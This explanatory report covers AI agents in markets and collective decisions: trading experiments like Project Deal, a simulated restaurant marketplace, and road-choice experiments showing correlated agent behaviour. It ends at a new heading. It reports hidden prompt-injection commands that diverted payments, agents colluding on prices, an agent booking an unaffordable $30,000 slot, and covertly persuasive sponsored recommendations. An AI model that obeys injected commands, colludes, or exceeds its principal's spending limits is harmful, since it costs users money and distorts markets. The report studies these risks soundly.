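# AI agents in human markets and collective decisions: separation, human influence and how to measure its loss

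## How people coordinate, and the ways an AI agent can take part

A coordination mechanism is a set of rules or habits that turns many people's choices into a joint outcome. Markets, discussions and votes are the most familiar kinds. People have long used helpers in them, from estate agents to proxies at shareholder meetings. Some of these helpers are now AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions in pursuit of a goal, such as making offers or casting votes, rather than only answering questions. AI agents may change how good the outcomes are for people and how much influence people keep over them. Both effects depend on the mechanism and on the agent's role in it.

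### Messages and rules

The economist Leonid Hurwicz gave the idea a mathematical form in 1960. In his account, participants send messages to one another or to a central point, and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007, *Asymmetric information and economic institutions*).

The Academy's worked example is a second-hand piano. Erika owns it, Peter might buy it, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. Each sends a message naming a price, and if Peter's is higher than Erika's, they trade halfway between the two. Erika has a reason to name more than the piano is worth to her, and Peter has a reason to name less than it is worth to him. Suppose each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1,000. In the best equilibrium, meaning a pair of bidding strategies that neither would gain by changing,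 the sale goes through only if the piano is worth at least $250 more to Peter than to Erika. If it is worth $400 to her and $600 to him, they don't trade, although any price in between would benefit both. About 56% of the sales that would benefit both go through. The missed sales are those with the smallest gains, so the completed ones still capture about 84% of the possible gains. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary trading mechanism can do better in this situation. The baseline for judging AI agents is therefore a market that already misses some beneficial trades without them.

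*Spectral signatures of gradual disempowerment*, by the research group Equilibria Network (2026), treats markets, discussion and voting as messages that pass along the links of a network. In a committee discussion, the messages are opinions. Five members who must settle a repair budget seldom have a written rule for turning their opinions into a figure. They talk until their numbers come close, or until the chair names one that nobody disputes. In a ballot, the messages are votes, and a very exact rule usually determines the result.

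Here, influence means how much a joint outcome would change if a participant's input changed. In the piano sale, Peter raises the price by $5 for every $10 he adds to a successful bid. If the five committee members average their figures, a member who asks for $1,000 more raises the budget by $200. Among nine voters under majority rule, one vote changes the result only when the other eight split four to four, which happens 27% of the time if each of them votes by coin toss. Otherwise the vote is counted but doesn't change the result.

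### Tool, adviser, delegate, independent participant

AI can enter any of these mechanisms in four ways, which differ in who decides on the message and who lives with the outcome.

An AI agent can take part as a tool, doing a routine task for a person who makes the decision and bears the result. For example, a seller has a chatbot tidy the wording of an advert, or a committee member has it add up the builders' quotes.

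An adviser recommends what to buy, say or vote for. The person still decides and bears the result, but chooses from what the adviser put forward. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) compares two shoppers. One searches Amazon directly and can scroll past the sponsored listings. The other sends an AI assistant and gets back a short list, so never sees the products the assistant dropped and cannot tell whether a seller paid for its place in the ranking.

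A delegate is an AI agent that acts for a particular person or organisation, called its principal. The delegate itself places the order, makes the counter-offer or casts the vote, within any limits the principal has set. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026). The principal bears the consequences, and in 2026 large companies wrote this into their terms. Since 24 November, Wells Fargo has treated every transaction that a customer's agent starts as authorised by the customer, and JPMorgan Chase will treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own from 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). An American appeals court reasoned similarly on 4 August 2026 in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop for its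 users. The court wrote that the user, not the agent, accesses Amazon's computers. That case continues. A bank's terms with its customer also do not settle what the maker of a faulty agent might owe that customer.

An agent can also take part without a principal. It might keep trading with money it has accumulated after the person who launched it stops giving instructions, or it might have its own vote in an online community. The agent makes the decisions, but it is hard to say who bears the consequences. It has no household to suffer a loss, so a bad outcome affects its trading partners, the other voters, or whoever pays for its computing, if that person can be identified.

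The difference between delegation and an agent acting on its own is one of degree. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) repeat a well-known test instruction for agents, which is to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. An agent given that instruction has a principal, but the principal has chosen very little beyond the goal.

### Faring well, having influence and noticing

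How well people fare, how much influence they have and whether they notice a change can vary independently. Erika and Peter have plenty of influence, since either alone can shift the price or stop the sale, but by using it they lose a deal that would have helped both.

Hadfield and Koh consider AI agents that buy for people with an imperfect picture of their tastes. If the agents' mistakes are independent and cancel out across a large market, prices hold steady. If the mistakes lean the same way, prices stop tracking what people want, and consumers' preferences have less influence on what firms charge and produce. Hadfield and Koh also describe a model by Dai and Koh (2024) in which such mistakes push prices down. The savings can outweigh the harm from buying the wrong things, so consumers can be better off even though their preferences carry less weight. This is a theoretical result, not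 a forecast, but it shows that low prices are poor evidence that consumers have kept their influence.

Noticing a loss of money or influence usually requires a comparison that no single participant can make. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative had 437 volunteers buy the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. At one supermarket in Washington a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59 or $4.79 depending on the shopper. The highest price was 20% above the lowest, but each shopper saw only one ordinary-looking price. Instacart described its price tests as limited and randomised, and ended them within two weeks of the report. People can lose influence unnoticed in the same way. Equilibria Network gives the example of a human trader whose bids still enter the order book, but only after faster AI traders have moved the price. The trader keeps the account and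 the right to trade, but the bids no longer have an effect. The concern is that gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, could proceed while everyone still takes part.

### Good service to each, a bad result for all

Agents that each serve their own user faithfully can still produce a bad joint result. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that faithful agents do not prevent conflict between people whose interests diverge. They give the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town and later cancels all but one.

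Suppose a town has ten restaurants with twenty tables each, and a hundred parties want to eat out on Saturday. If each party books once, there is room to spare. If each party's agent books a table at every restaurant, the first twenty parties hold all 200 tables and the other eighty get none. If the twenty cancel their extra bookings too late for others to use them, eighty parties stay home while 180 tables sit empty. The twenty would have been no worse off if others had used those tables. No agent malfunctioned, and a party that tells its own agent to book less only makes itself less likely to get a table. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, model the choice and design of agents as a game of this sort, in which the best agent for one person depends on which agents others deploy, and individually sensible choices can settle into a combination that harms everyone.

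American banks worry about a financial version of the restaurant problem. Checking accounts pay roughly 0.1% on average, and agents could move the money into alternatives that yield 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, a household would earn at least $330 a year instead of $10. National Law Review reports one estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. Much of that money would go to savers, so it would not be a loss to the public. Any collective harm would come from banks lending less after losing cheap deposits, or from many agents withdrawing money at once.

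Hammond and colleagues sort such failures into three types. The restaurant case is *conflict*, a term they use for any situation where agents have different goals and reach an outcome that could have been better for some without being worse for the rest. *Miscoordination* is failure among agents that share a goal. The researchers produced an example by training one model on American driving conventions and another on Indian ones, so that one pulled right for an emergency vehicle and the other left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, now long out of date, and the test shows how conventions clash more than what current agents can do.

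*Collusion* is cooperation where the public needs competition. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and Assad and colleagues found that margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating. They don't predict the same for conflict and collusion, which stem from agents' incentives. More capable agents may pursue those incentives more effectively.

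### How much agents already buy, book and negotiate

In commerce, far more people use AI for advice than let it act for them. Some 59% of American shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping over the Black Friday weekend of 2026, according to a retail federation figure in *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026). *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports an October poll for Visa in which 54% of American adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trusted it to handle transactions.

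Sales estimates show the same divide. Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, predicted that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of the $357 billion in worldwide online sales during the week of Black Friday, or 21%, according to Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents*. The consultancy Bain attributes only 0.4% of worldwide e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value to agents, according to iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026). The two firms measure different things, and Salesforce's figure depends heavily on the loose term "influence", but its share of sales value is still about a hundred times Bain's.

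The payment company Stripe has the most direct count. Between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2025, agents placed about $20 million of orders through Link, Stripe's digital wallet (Landymore, 2026, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*). Stripe processed $40 billion in total over the same days, so the agents' orders made up about five cents of every $100. Link carries only part of the agent purchases that Stripe handles. Daily agent spending through the wallet rose almost 80-fold between early September and mid-November (Inc. Russia, 2026).

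In the latest week on record before Black Friday, more than 40% of that spending went on flights, hotels and other travel. Agents have spent far less on short errands. etailment's *Uber Eats* (2026) reports that in the week around Halloween, agents booked four Uber rides and placed 500 Uber Eats orders, out of roughly 320 million rides and orders. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, observed that booking a ride in the app takes 50 seconds on average. Planning travel takes much longer, which probably explains some of the difference.

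Agents' role in negotiation is harder to assess. The Straits Times' *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies* lists negotiating deals and making phone calls among the functions of Muse, the free personal agent that Meta released in autumn 2026. This shows that people can delegate bargaining, but not how often they do or what they gain.

The quality of the service is uneven. Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance, and 57% of the trips ended in a purchase or a suggestion that fitted the shopper's needs. Many agents misread preferences or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work with a games console. Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access* describes a smaller trial by the advertising agency Dentsu, in which Muse considered only one brand in eight of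 the ten tasks that didn't specify one. A buyer who got a decent pair of running shoes that way would have had no reason to suspect that Muse hadn't compared brands.

Use is also low partly because some companies block or restrict agents. Amazon has blocked Muse from its store and United Airlines prohibits third-party agents from booking flights, while Walmart plans to admit Muse on its own terms. One retailer in Dentsu's trial blocked all 158 of the agents' requests. These policies can change faster than shoppers' habits, and Amazon is reportedly reconsidering its ban.

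## Agents that buy, sell and bargain for people

To close a deal for someone, an agent has to learn what that person wants, search for a buyer or seller, exchange offers, agree on terms and settle (the point at which goods and money change hands). Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was an experiment in which the AI company had its model Claude trade second-hand goods for its employees. In one deal that went through all five steps, Rowan wanted a bicycle and Celine had a broken folding one to sell.

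### One bicycle, five steps

Claude first interviewed each employee, for less than ten minutes, about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Rowan asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways this step can fail. People can't put everything they want into words, and an agent can misread what they do say. Better models reduce the misreading, but they can't supply preferences that nobody mentioned. One of Rowan's colleagues ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

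A sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), measured how well agents could predict the preferences of the people they acted for. Employees in six offices gave away books through agents, and each employee also ranked ten books. After a five-minute chat with the employee, the agent's ranking agreed with the employee's on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat. Still, the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about the people they acted for, and much less because they traded badly.

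The second step is search. Rowan's agent posted a request in a Slack channel and Celine's agent answered it, but in a larger market an agent has to decide what to look at and when to stop. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University had eight models buy coffee in a simulated shop where each product detail required a separate request, according to Market Business News' *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*. Given a vague goal and free requests, the models found the lowest price per unit of weight in 89% of sessions. When each request carried a simulated cost of $10, they found it in 29%, often because they never requested the packet's weight. Stopping early was partly sensible, since saving a little on coffee isn't worth $10. But when the instructions named the lowest price per weight as the goal, the models found it in 83% of sessions at the same cost.

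Celine's agent then suggested $75, Rowan's countered with $55, and they settled on $65. Rowan's agent had announced in its first message that he could spend up to $100, which most people would keep to themselves when haggling. This probably did little harm, because everyone in the experiment had the same $100. Agents can also concede too much when selling. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), employees goaded an AI shopkeeper into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. A player may also get less just because others know it is an AI, which is the subject of *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026).

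Once the two agents agreed, the deal was final, and neither Rowan nor Celine had a chance to approve it. Anthropic doesn't recommend this for real use. According to Realtid's *AI börjar shoppa loss*, the founder of an automation company told CBS News that a customer's agent had booked a $30,000 speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos, which the customer couldn't afford. An agent can also err by refusing. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), on bargaining between companies in a supply chain, counts both delay and accepting terms worse than no deal as ways an agent can destroy value.

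Settlement was easy for colleagues, who met and handed over their things. Between strangers, the seller may not exist, and a fake website can collect an agent's payment details. It is also unclear who should pay for a faulty purchase. Shahidi and colleagues describe an unresolved choice between holding users responsible for careless delegation and holding developers responsible even if they were not careless. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive covers software and its updates. Some American banks treat whatever an agent buys as authorised by the customer.

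### What a stronger model was worth

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same 69 employees from its San Francisco office and the same goods. In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Because the assignment was random, people with Haiku agents were not systematically more likely to offer worse goods or name lower prices. The employees didn't know that the models differed, and they didn't learn which market was real until the end. In the real market, which had only Opus agents, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

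Anthropic compared sales of the same item across markets and estimates that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each effect is at least a fifth of the median price of $12, or about an eighth of the mean price of $20.05. In the mixed markets, people with Opus also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Their items were about seven percentage points more likely to sell, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

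The gaps were sometimes much larger for single items. When Haiku sold Celine's bicycle to Rowan, it got $38 instead of $65. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, attracted several bidders and sold it for $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35. This suggests that finding interested buyers mattered as well as haggling, and a person with a weaker agent loses money if it is worse at either. Anthropic randomised the agents but not the deals they chose to make, so if Opus found better opportunities, the price estimates may overstate its skill at bargaining.

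The participants barely noticed any of this. They rated the fairness of deals made by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 means fair to both sides. Twenty-eight people had an Opus agent in one mixed market and a Haiku agent in the other. When asked to rank what they had bought and sold in each, 17 ranked the Opus market higher and 11 the Haiku market. If people were equally likely to prefer either, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

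Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The respondents even saw the results of all four markets, which ordinary shoppers never do. But 28 people are too few to rule out a moderate preference for Opus, because a conventional statistical test would have detected one only if the split had reached 20 to 8.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for that, Anthropic found a difference of about $1, which could easily be chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics paid no less. One possible reason is that the interviews had already set people's prices, so asking for toughness changed little except the tone. Anthropic notes some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found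 that people's prompting strategies affect how their agents perform. But in the sequel, when Anthropic re-ran the book markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions.

The sample limits how far these results generalize. The participants were volunteers from one AI company, trading with colleagues they would meet again and spending money their employer had given them. Of the 69 participants, 61 started the survey and 52 finished it. Both models came from the same developer and date from 2025. The experiment compared strong agents with weak ones. Because no participants bargained for themselves, it can't show whether either kind of agent did better than people would have. Participants liked the service, and 46% said they would pay for something similar.

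### A simulated town of restaurants

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to test how agents cope with many sellers, some of them dishonest. A market of 69 colleagues is too small and too friendly to test this. In the larger version of the simulation, 100 agents shop for invented customers and 300 represent invented businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. Each customer wants one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches, sends messages, receives offers and pays.

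The scoring is all or nothing:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. Bansal and colleagues set the value of an order that fits at twice the average price of the dishes. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas and outdoor seating. If flautas cost $11 on average, an order that meets both requirements is worth $22 to the customer. An agent that gets this for $10 leaves the customer $12 better off. If the agent pays $10 at a restaurant with no outdoor seating, the customer is $10 worse off. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses across all customers. They compare it with the best possible total, where every customer gets the cheapest restaurant that meets all their needs.

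Agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the ideal when they were given the three best matches for each request. They did less well when they had to write their own search queries and page through the results, but the leading commercial models still did better than a rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes, regardless of amenities. Talking to the restaurants' agents evidently helped, since the models could only learn about seating or parking that way.

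When the list of search results grew from three businesses to 100, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many were listed. The researchers suspect that unsuitable restaurants filled the agents' working memory and sent early offers that the agents accepted too readily.

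The bias towards early offers appeared in every model. Agents took the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and almost never the third. Bansal and colleagues put the usual advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, though it was only 4.5 times in the mildest case, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. A buyer loses nothing by accepting the first adequate offer if later ones are no better. But a restaurant that knows about the habit gains more from replying faster than from offering a better or cheaper meal, and over time that could leave customers with worse choices.

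Some simulated businesses cheated by inventing awards and reviews, warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or hiding commands to the customer's agent in their descriptions (prompt injection). Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. When the customer's agent ran on GPT-4o or either of two smaller open models, hidden commands often diverted every payment to the business that used them.

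The simulated customers and businesses never learn from one deal to the next. In a real market, buyers could stop using an agent that kept choosing badly and sellers could refine their tricks, so the long-run result could be better or worse than in the simulation.

### Fake bargains and guesses about wealth

Crude tricks still work on some newer models. Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* had nine models choose Christmas presents from shelves of ten listings. One listing was an obvious fake, with a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price no more than a quarter of the others'. Claude Opus never bought it in 360 shopping trips. The top models from Google and OpenAI bought it in 16% and 22% of trips, and Claude Haiku in 60%.

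Agents bought the fake 53% of the time when shoppers asked for the best value, compared with 19% when shoppers stated no preference. Listing the fake first nearly doubled its sales, although Bansal and colleagues had found that the order of search results barely affected the choices of the leading models of 2025. The agents wrote 315 times that a deal looked suspicious, and in 137 of those cases they bought the fake anyway. They could ask the shopper before buying but did so only ten times, always about the size of some slippers. The shops were invented, so the test can't show how often real customers lose money this way.

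An agent with access to its user's personal details can also make the mistake of recommending more expensive options to wealthier users. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the emails and personal details of 32 invented users and had them recommend flights, health insurance and doctoral programmes. The requests and the 200 options in each category were the same for every user, but eight of the models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps, with its recommendations costing wealthy users $198 more for a flight and $284 more a month for insurance. On average across the models, recommended flights cost $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for poorer users than when the agents had no information about the user.

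Some of this could be good service, since a wealthy traveller may well prefer a better seat. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that the gap alone doesn't show harm. The failure was clearer when users asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash offered a wealthy user one at $336 and a poorer user one at $128, according to *I ty, Brutusie?*, a report on the study in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. A firm price limit restrained most models.

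Hiding the user's financial details almost eliminated the gap in flight prices, leaving $17 at most. Hiding other details could widen the gap. For example, hiding employment information increased GPT-5.5's gap on insurance from $122 to $171 a month, apparently because the model relied more on the financial information it still had.

### Why economists expect buyers to gain

Besides paying the price, a buyer may have to find out what other sellers charge, negotiate, write a contract and check that the seller keeps to it. Economists call the costs of this work transaction costs, and in 1937 Ronald Coase used them to explain why firms do some things themselves instead of buying them in the market. Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents could do much of this work at very low cost.

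Suppose plumbers' quotes for a job are spread evenly between $100 and $200, and getting each quote takes $10 worth of a householder's time. A second quote lowers the expected best price from $150 to $133, which justifies the extra $10. A third would lower it by only $8 more, so the householder stops at two. An agent that can get quotes for 10 cents each should collect 31, which lowers the expected best price to about $103. Including search costs, the householder's total falls from $153 to $106. About $30 of the $47 saved comes out of what the plumber receives, and the other $17 is saved search effort.

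Agents can keep bargaining with little human effort, which should help people most when the other side has more practice. A family buys a home perhaps once a decade and deals with people who sell homes every week. An agent could give the family some of that experience and spend months on a negotiation that the family would want to finish in an afternoon. Companies could also gain by having agents bargain with small suppliers that aren't worth a manager's time, although *When LLM Agents Negotiate* points out that an agent's systematic errors would then be repeated across all those contracts.

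Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to weaken business models that depend on customers' mistakes, such as phone contracts that people choose because they misjudge how much they will call. If agents reliably sent buyers to better products, firms would have more reason to improve what they sell, but the tests with fake bargains give reason to doubt that agents would be that reliable.

With agents, some markets could adopt rules that are too demanding for people today. Certain methods of matching workers with jobs work best if everyone ranks hundreds of options, which few people would do. In an experiment that Shahidi and colleagues describe, crowdworkers wrote a few sentences about the tasks they liked, and a language model used those descriptions to rank large sets of tasks. Its rankings were more accurate than people's own rankings of smaller sets.

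The same economists are cautious about prices. After the internet made prices easier to compare, sellers still charged different prices for the same product, partly because they found new ways to make comparison difficult. Many economists had predicted that prices would converge. The prediction for agents also assumes that sellers compete, but groups of Claude agents sometimes colluded in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026).

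### When everybody's agent asks

The plumbing example leaves out the plumbers' time. Each job now produces 31 requests for a quote instead of two. If preparing a quote costs a plumber $5, plumbers together spend $155 quoting for a job that pays about $103. They would have to ignore most requests, charge for quotes or have their own agents prepare them. If their agents could do it for a few cents, the congestion would disappear, so the economists' case depends on how cheaply the people who receive requests can automate their replies.

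Many employers report receiving several times as many job applications as in earlier years, now that AI can write a tailored cover letter in seconds. A good letter is also less informative, because it no longer shows that the applicant made an effort. Shahidi and colleagues warn that employers may find it harder to pick the right person, even though each applicant has good reason to use AI.

Agents may also change customer service. One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* predicts that they will overwhelm service lines that firms built for people. It describes how Meta's Muse noticed an airline credit that was about to expire and, when asked, contacted the airline to request an extension. In The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a columnist reports that Muse offered to phone an internet provider's retention team and ask for a lower bill. Such discounts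 exist because few customers bother to ask. If every customer's agent called, the provider would have little reason to keep offering them, and everyone would pay for the cost of handling the calls.

### Unequal agents

Software costs almost nothing to copy, so good AI agents need not be scarce the way star lawyers are. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect AI agents to command lower fees than human ones. They see an exception if agents perform better with more computing. People might then spend heavily on agents for important deals, while free users get a restricted version.

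Project Deal and the Christmas test both point to a gap between cheap and expensive models, and in each, the models at the two ends of the range came from the same company. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) reviews earlier simulations of agents bargaining with one another, which also showed large differences in performance, along with overspending and unreasonable purchases. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that an economy of such agents could worsen inequality. They expect money and goods to pass freely between agents' markets and human ones, so a household would bear its agent's losses directly.

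Much of the advantage comes at someone else's expense, since the buyer pays the extra $2.68 that an Opus seller gets. If everybody switched to the stronger model, these gains would largely cancel out, but everybody would still be paying for the model. Better agents can also create value by making deals that weaker ones miss, but Project Deal offers little sign of that. The real market, where everyone had Opus, accounted for 186 of the 782 deals in all four markets, slightly less than a quarter. One market isn't enough to be sure, but the stronger model may have moved deals from some people to others more than it added new ones.

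### The provider's interests

An agent may also work for the company that supplies it. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that people bring with them from one that a shop or platform lends them, as a bowling alley lends shoes. The platform's agent can be convenient and have detailed information about the platform's products, but it can steer customers towards whatever earns the platform most, and it may never check other shops.

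Bringing an agent from an AI company doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because some of these companies also earn money from advertising or sales. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), ChatGPT can show sponsored messages below its answers on its free and low-cost plans, and Perplexity lets people buy products directly. So far, companies usually label the adverts clearly.

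Labels may not protect people when a chatbot makes the sales pitch in conversation. City News Service's *AI Shopping Assistants That May Have Their Own Agendas* reports an experiment in which Princeton researchers had 2,012 people choose a book from a catalogue where one title in five was secretly sponsored. A chatbot that tried to persuade them nearly tripled the share who chose a sponsored book, to 61%. Adding a "sponsored" label lowered the share only to 55.5%, and participants rated the persuasive chatbots as more satisfying than plain search. A chatbot instructed to sell is much more forceful than an advert below an answer, so the experiment shows what a provider could do if it chose to.

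Users can partly counter an agent's bias towards sponsored products. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports tests on twelve models with this bias. A short request from the user removed it in all twelve, but harmful sponsored products remained a problem. The user also has to suspect a bias and be there to read the answer. Someone who has delegated the whole purchase may see only the receipt.

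## What happens when many similar agents act at once

AI agents that share a model, a prompt or a source of information tend to make correlated choices, meaning choices that move together. A crowd of them then carries less information than its size suggests. Suppose n agents each make a choice, and the average correlation between any two choices is ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means always identical. Together they carry the information of

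n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent choices. At a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 agents count as about 10.

Averaging n independent choices divides their variance, a measure of how widely they scatter, by n, because individual errors partly cancel. If the choices have a correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of the average is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times larger than it would be if they were independent, because the agents share part of their error and averaging doesn't remove it. Survey statisticians make the same correction when they interview several members of one household.

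A correlation of 0.1 between agents' choices would be hard to notice in any two agents. If each picks one of two options half the time, they agree in 55% of cases instead of 50%. But in a crowd of 1,000, the share choosing the first option typically strays about 16 percentage points from one half, compared with 1.6 points if the choices are independent. Adding agents barely reduces this variation, since even with a million the share varies about as much as it would with 10 independent agents. The same arithmetic applies to blocs of delegates in a vote.

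### Two roads and a warning

Correlation does obvious damage on roads, where drivers do best if their choices differ. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents choose each day between two identical roads. Travel time on a road is 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers using it. If a share p takes the first road, the average trip in minutes is

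p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 60 + 160(p − ½)²

A trip takes 60 minutes if 50 drivers split evenly between two roads, and 100 minutes if they all pick the same one. Drivers who chose by coin toss would average 60.8 minutes, because 50 tosses seldom split evenly. If the correlation between any two drivers' choices were 0.1, the split would vary as much as it would with about 8 independent drivers, and the average trip would rise to 64.7 minutes.

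Each agent was a separate copy of GPT-5.4 mini and could not communicate with the others. It had a record of the roads it had taken and its travel times over the past five days. In three of the four versions of the experiment, all agents also received the same morning message. Each version had ten runs of 60 days.

| Morning message | Average trip | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Almost all changed roads every day |
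| Yesterday's travel time on both roads | 71 minutes | Swung back and forth, but less |
| Name of yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes | Stayed fairly close to an even split |
| The same tip plus a warning | 95 minutes | About 96% stayed on one road |

The first row shows that agents can act alike without any shared message. On the second day of one run, 29 agents took the slower road and 21 took the other. All 29 then switched and 19 of the 21 stayed, so 48 agents took the same road the next day. Then nearly all the agents switched again.

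The one-sentence warning told the agents that many drivers were expected to see the same tip and switch, so the recommended road might become congested. Most agents therefore stayed on the crowded road, which left the recommended road almost empty, so the next morning's message recommended it again. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, a trip on the crowded road took 95 minutes. Any one of those 47 could have switched alone and arrived in 26 minutes, but few did. In a smaller version with 20 agents, an agent occasionally tried the empty road but usually went back the next day. Ezaki and colleagues extended the ten runs to 100 days, and the pattern persisted in all ten.

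Similar agents can waste a road's capacity by switching roads together from one day to the next or by all favoring the same road every day. The effective number of independent choices describes only the day-to-day switching. Under the warning, that switching was tiny. Nearly all of the lost time came from agents consistently favoring the same road, with each taking the recommended one only about 4% of the time, so a group like that could look stable while performing terribly.

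Warning only some of the agents worked much better than warning all of them. In groups of 20, where the agents that weren't warned received yesterday's travel times, the average trip took 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with five, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20. About 70% of the agents that saw travel times chose the less crowded road. This was slightly too many for an even split, so a few agents avoiding that road brought the group closer to one.

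### Other models and more reasoning

The warning shifted other models in the same direction, but usually with milder results. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash already tended to avoid the recommended road when they got only the tip. Adding the warning made them avoid it more and lengthened the average trip by about 3 minutes for Haiku and 5 minutes for Gemini. None of their groups stuck to one road the way the GPT-5.4 mini groups did.

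Reasoning before answering helped GPT-5.4 mini. With the warning, its average trip fell from 91.5 minutes without reasoning to 70 with low reasoning effort and 75 with medium effort. Reasoning hurt the newer GPT-6 Luna. Without it, Luna's groups never got stuck, but at the default medium effort all ten did, including the five that received only the tip. Their trips averaged 92 minutes with the tip and 90 with the warning. In 88% of the decisions that Ezaki and colleagues examined from one of these runs, Luna's stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, but anticipating the crowd doesn't help an agent if all the others anticipate it in the same way.

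The researchers instructed the agents in every prompt to consider how others might react to the information, which may have encouraged this second-guessing. They also didn't mix different models under the same message, so the experiment can't show how much a variety of models would help.

### People on the same roads

The researchers then recruited 240 people to play in twelve groups of 20, with a bonus for shorter trips. Their trips averaged 62.0 minutes when they saw yesterday's travel times and 61.8 when they got the tip and the warning, which is what 20 people would average by tossing coins. Agent groups of the same size averaged 73 and 96 minutes.

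Most people said that the messages influenced them, but they responded in different ways. Throughout the session, some consistently took the road that looked faster and others consistently avoided it. Under the warning, 98 of 100 agents took the recommended road less than a tenth of the time, but only 11 of 120 people did. People's varied habits are a plausible reason for the even split, although the experiment didn't isolate their effect.

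Another 240 people shared the roads with agents, all under the tip and the warning.

| Group of 20 | Average for people | Average for agents | Average for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 people, 5 agents | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 people, 10 agents | 57 minutes | 67 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 5 people, 15 agents | 44 minutes | 80 minutes | 71 minutes |

The more agents there were, the more often people took the road the agents avoided. With 15 agents, people chose it 91% of the time. They apparently learned this from their own trips, since they knew that some players were AI but had a poor idea of how many. On average they guessed 63% when the true share was 25%, and 69% when it was 75%.

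Five people could do little to shorten the group's average trip. If all 15 agents take one road, the average is still 70 minutes even when everyone else takes the other, and the people came within about a minute of that limit. They also did very well for themselves, while the agents' trips took 80 minutes. If each agent were driving somebody to work, the people who delegated would be stuck in traffic, and the 71-minute average would not show this.

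### Why a seller might not undercut

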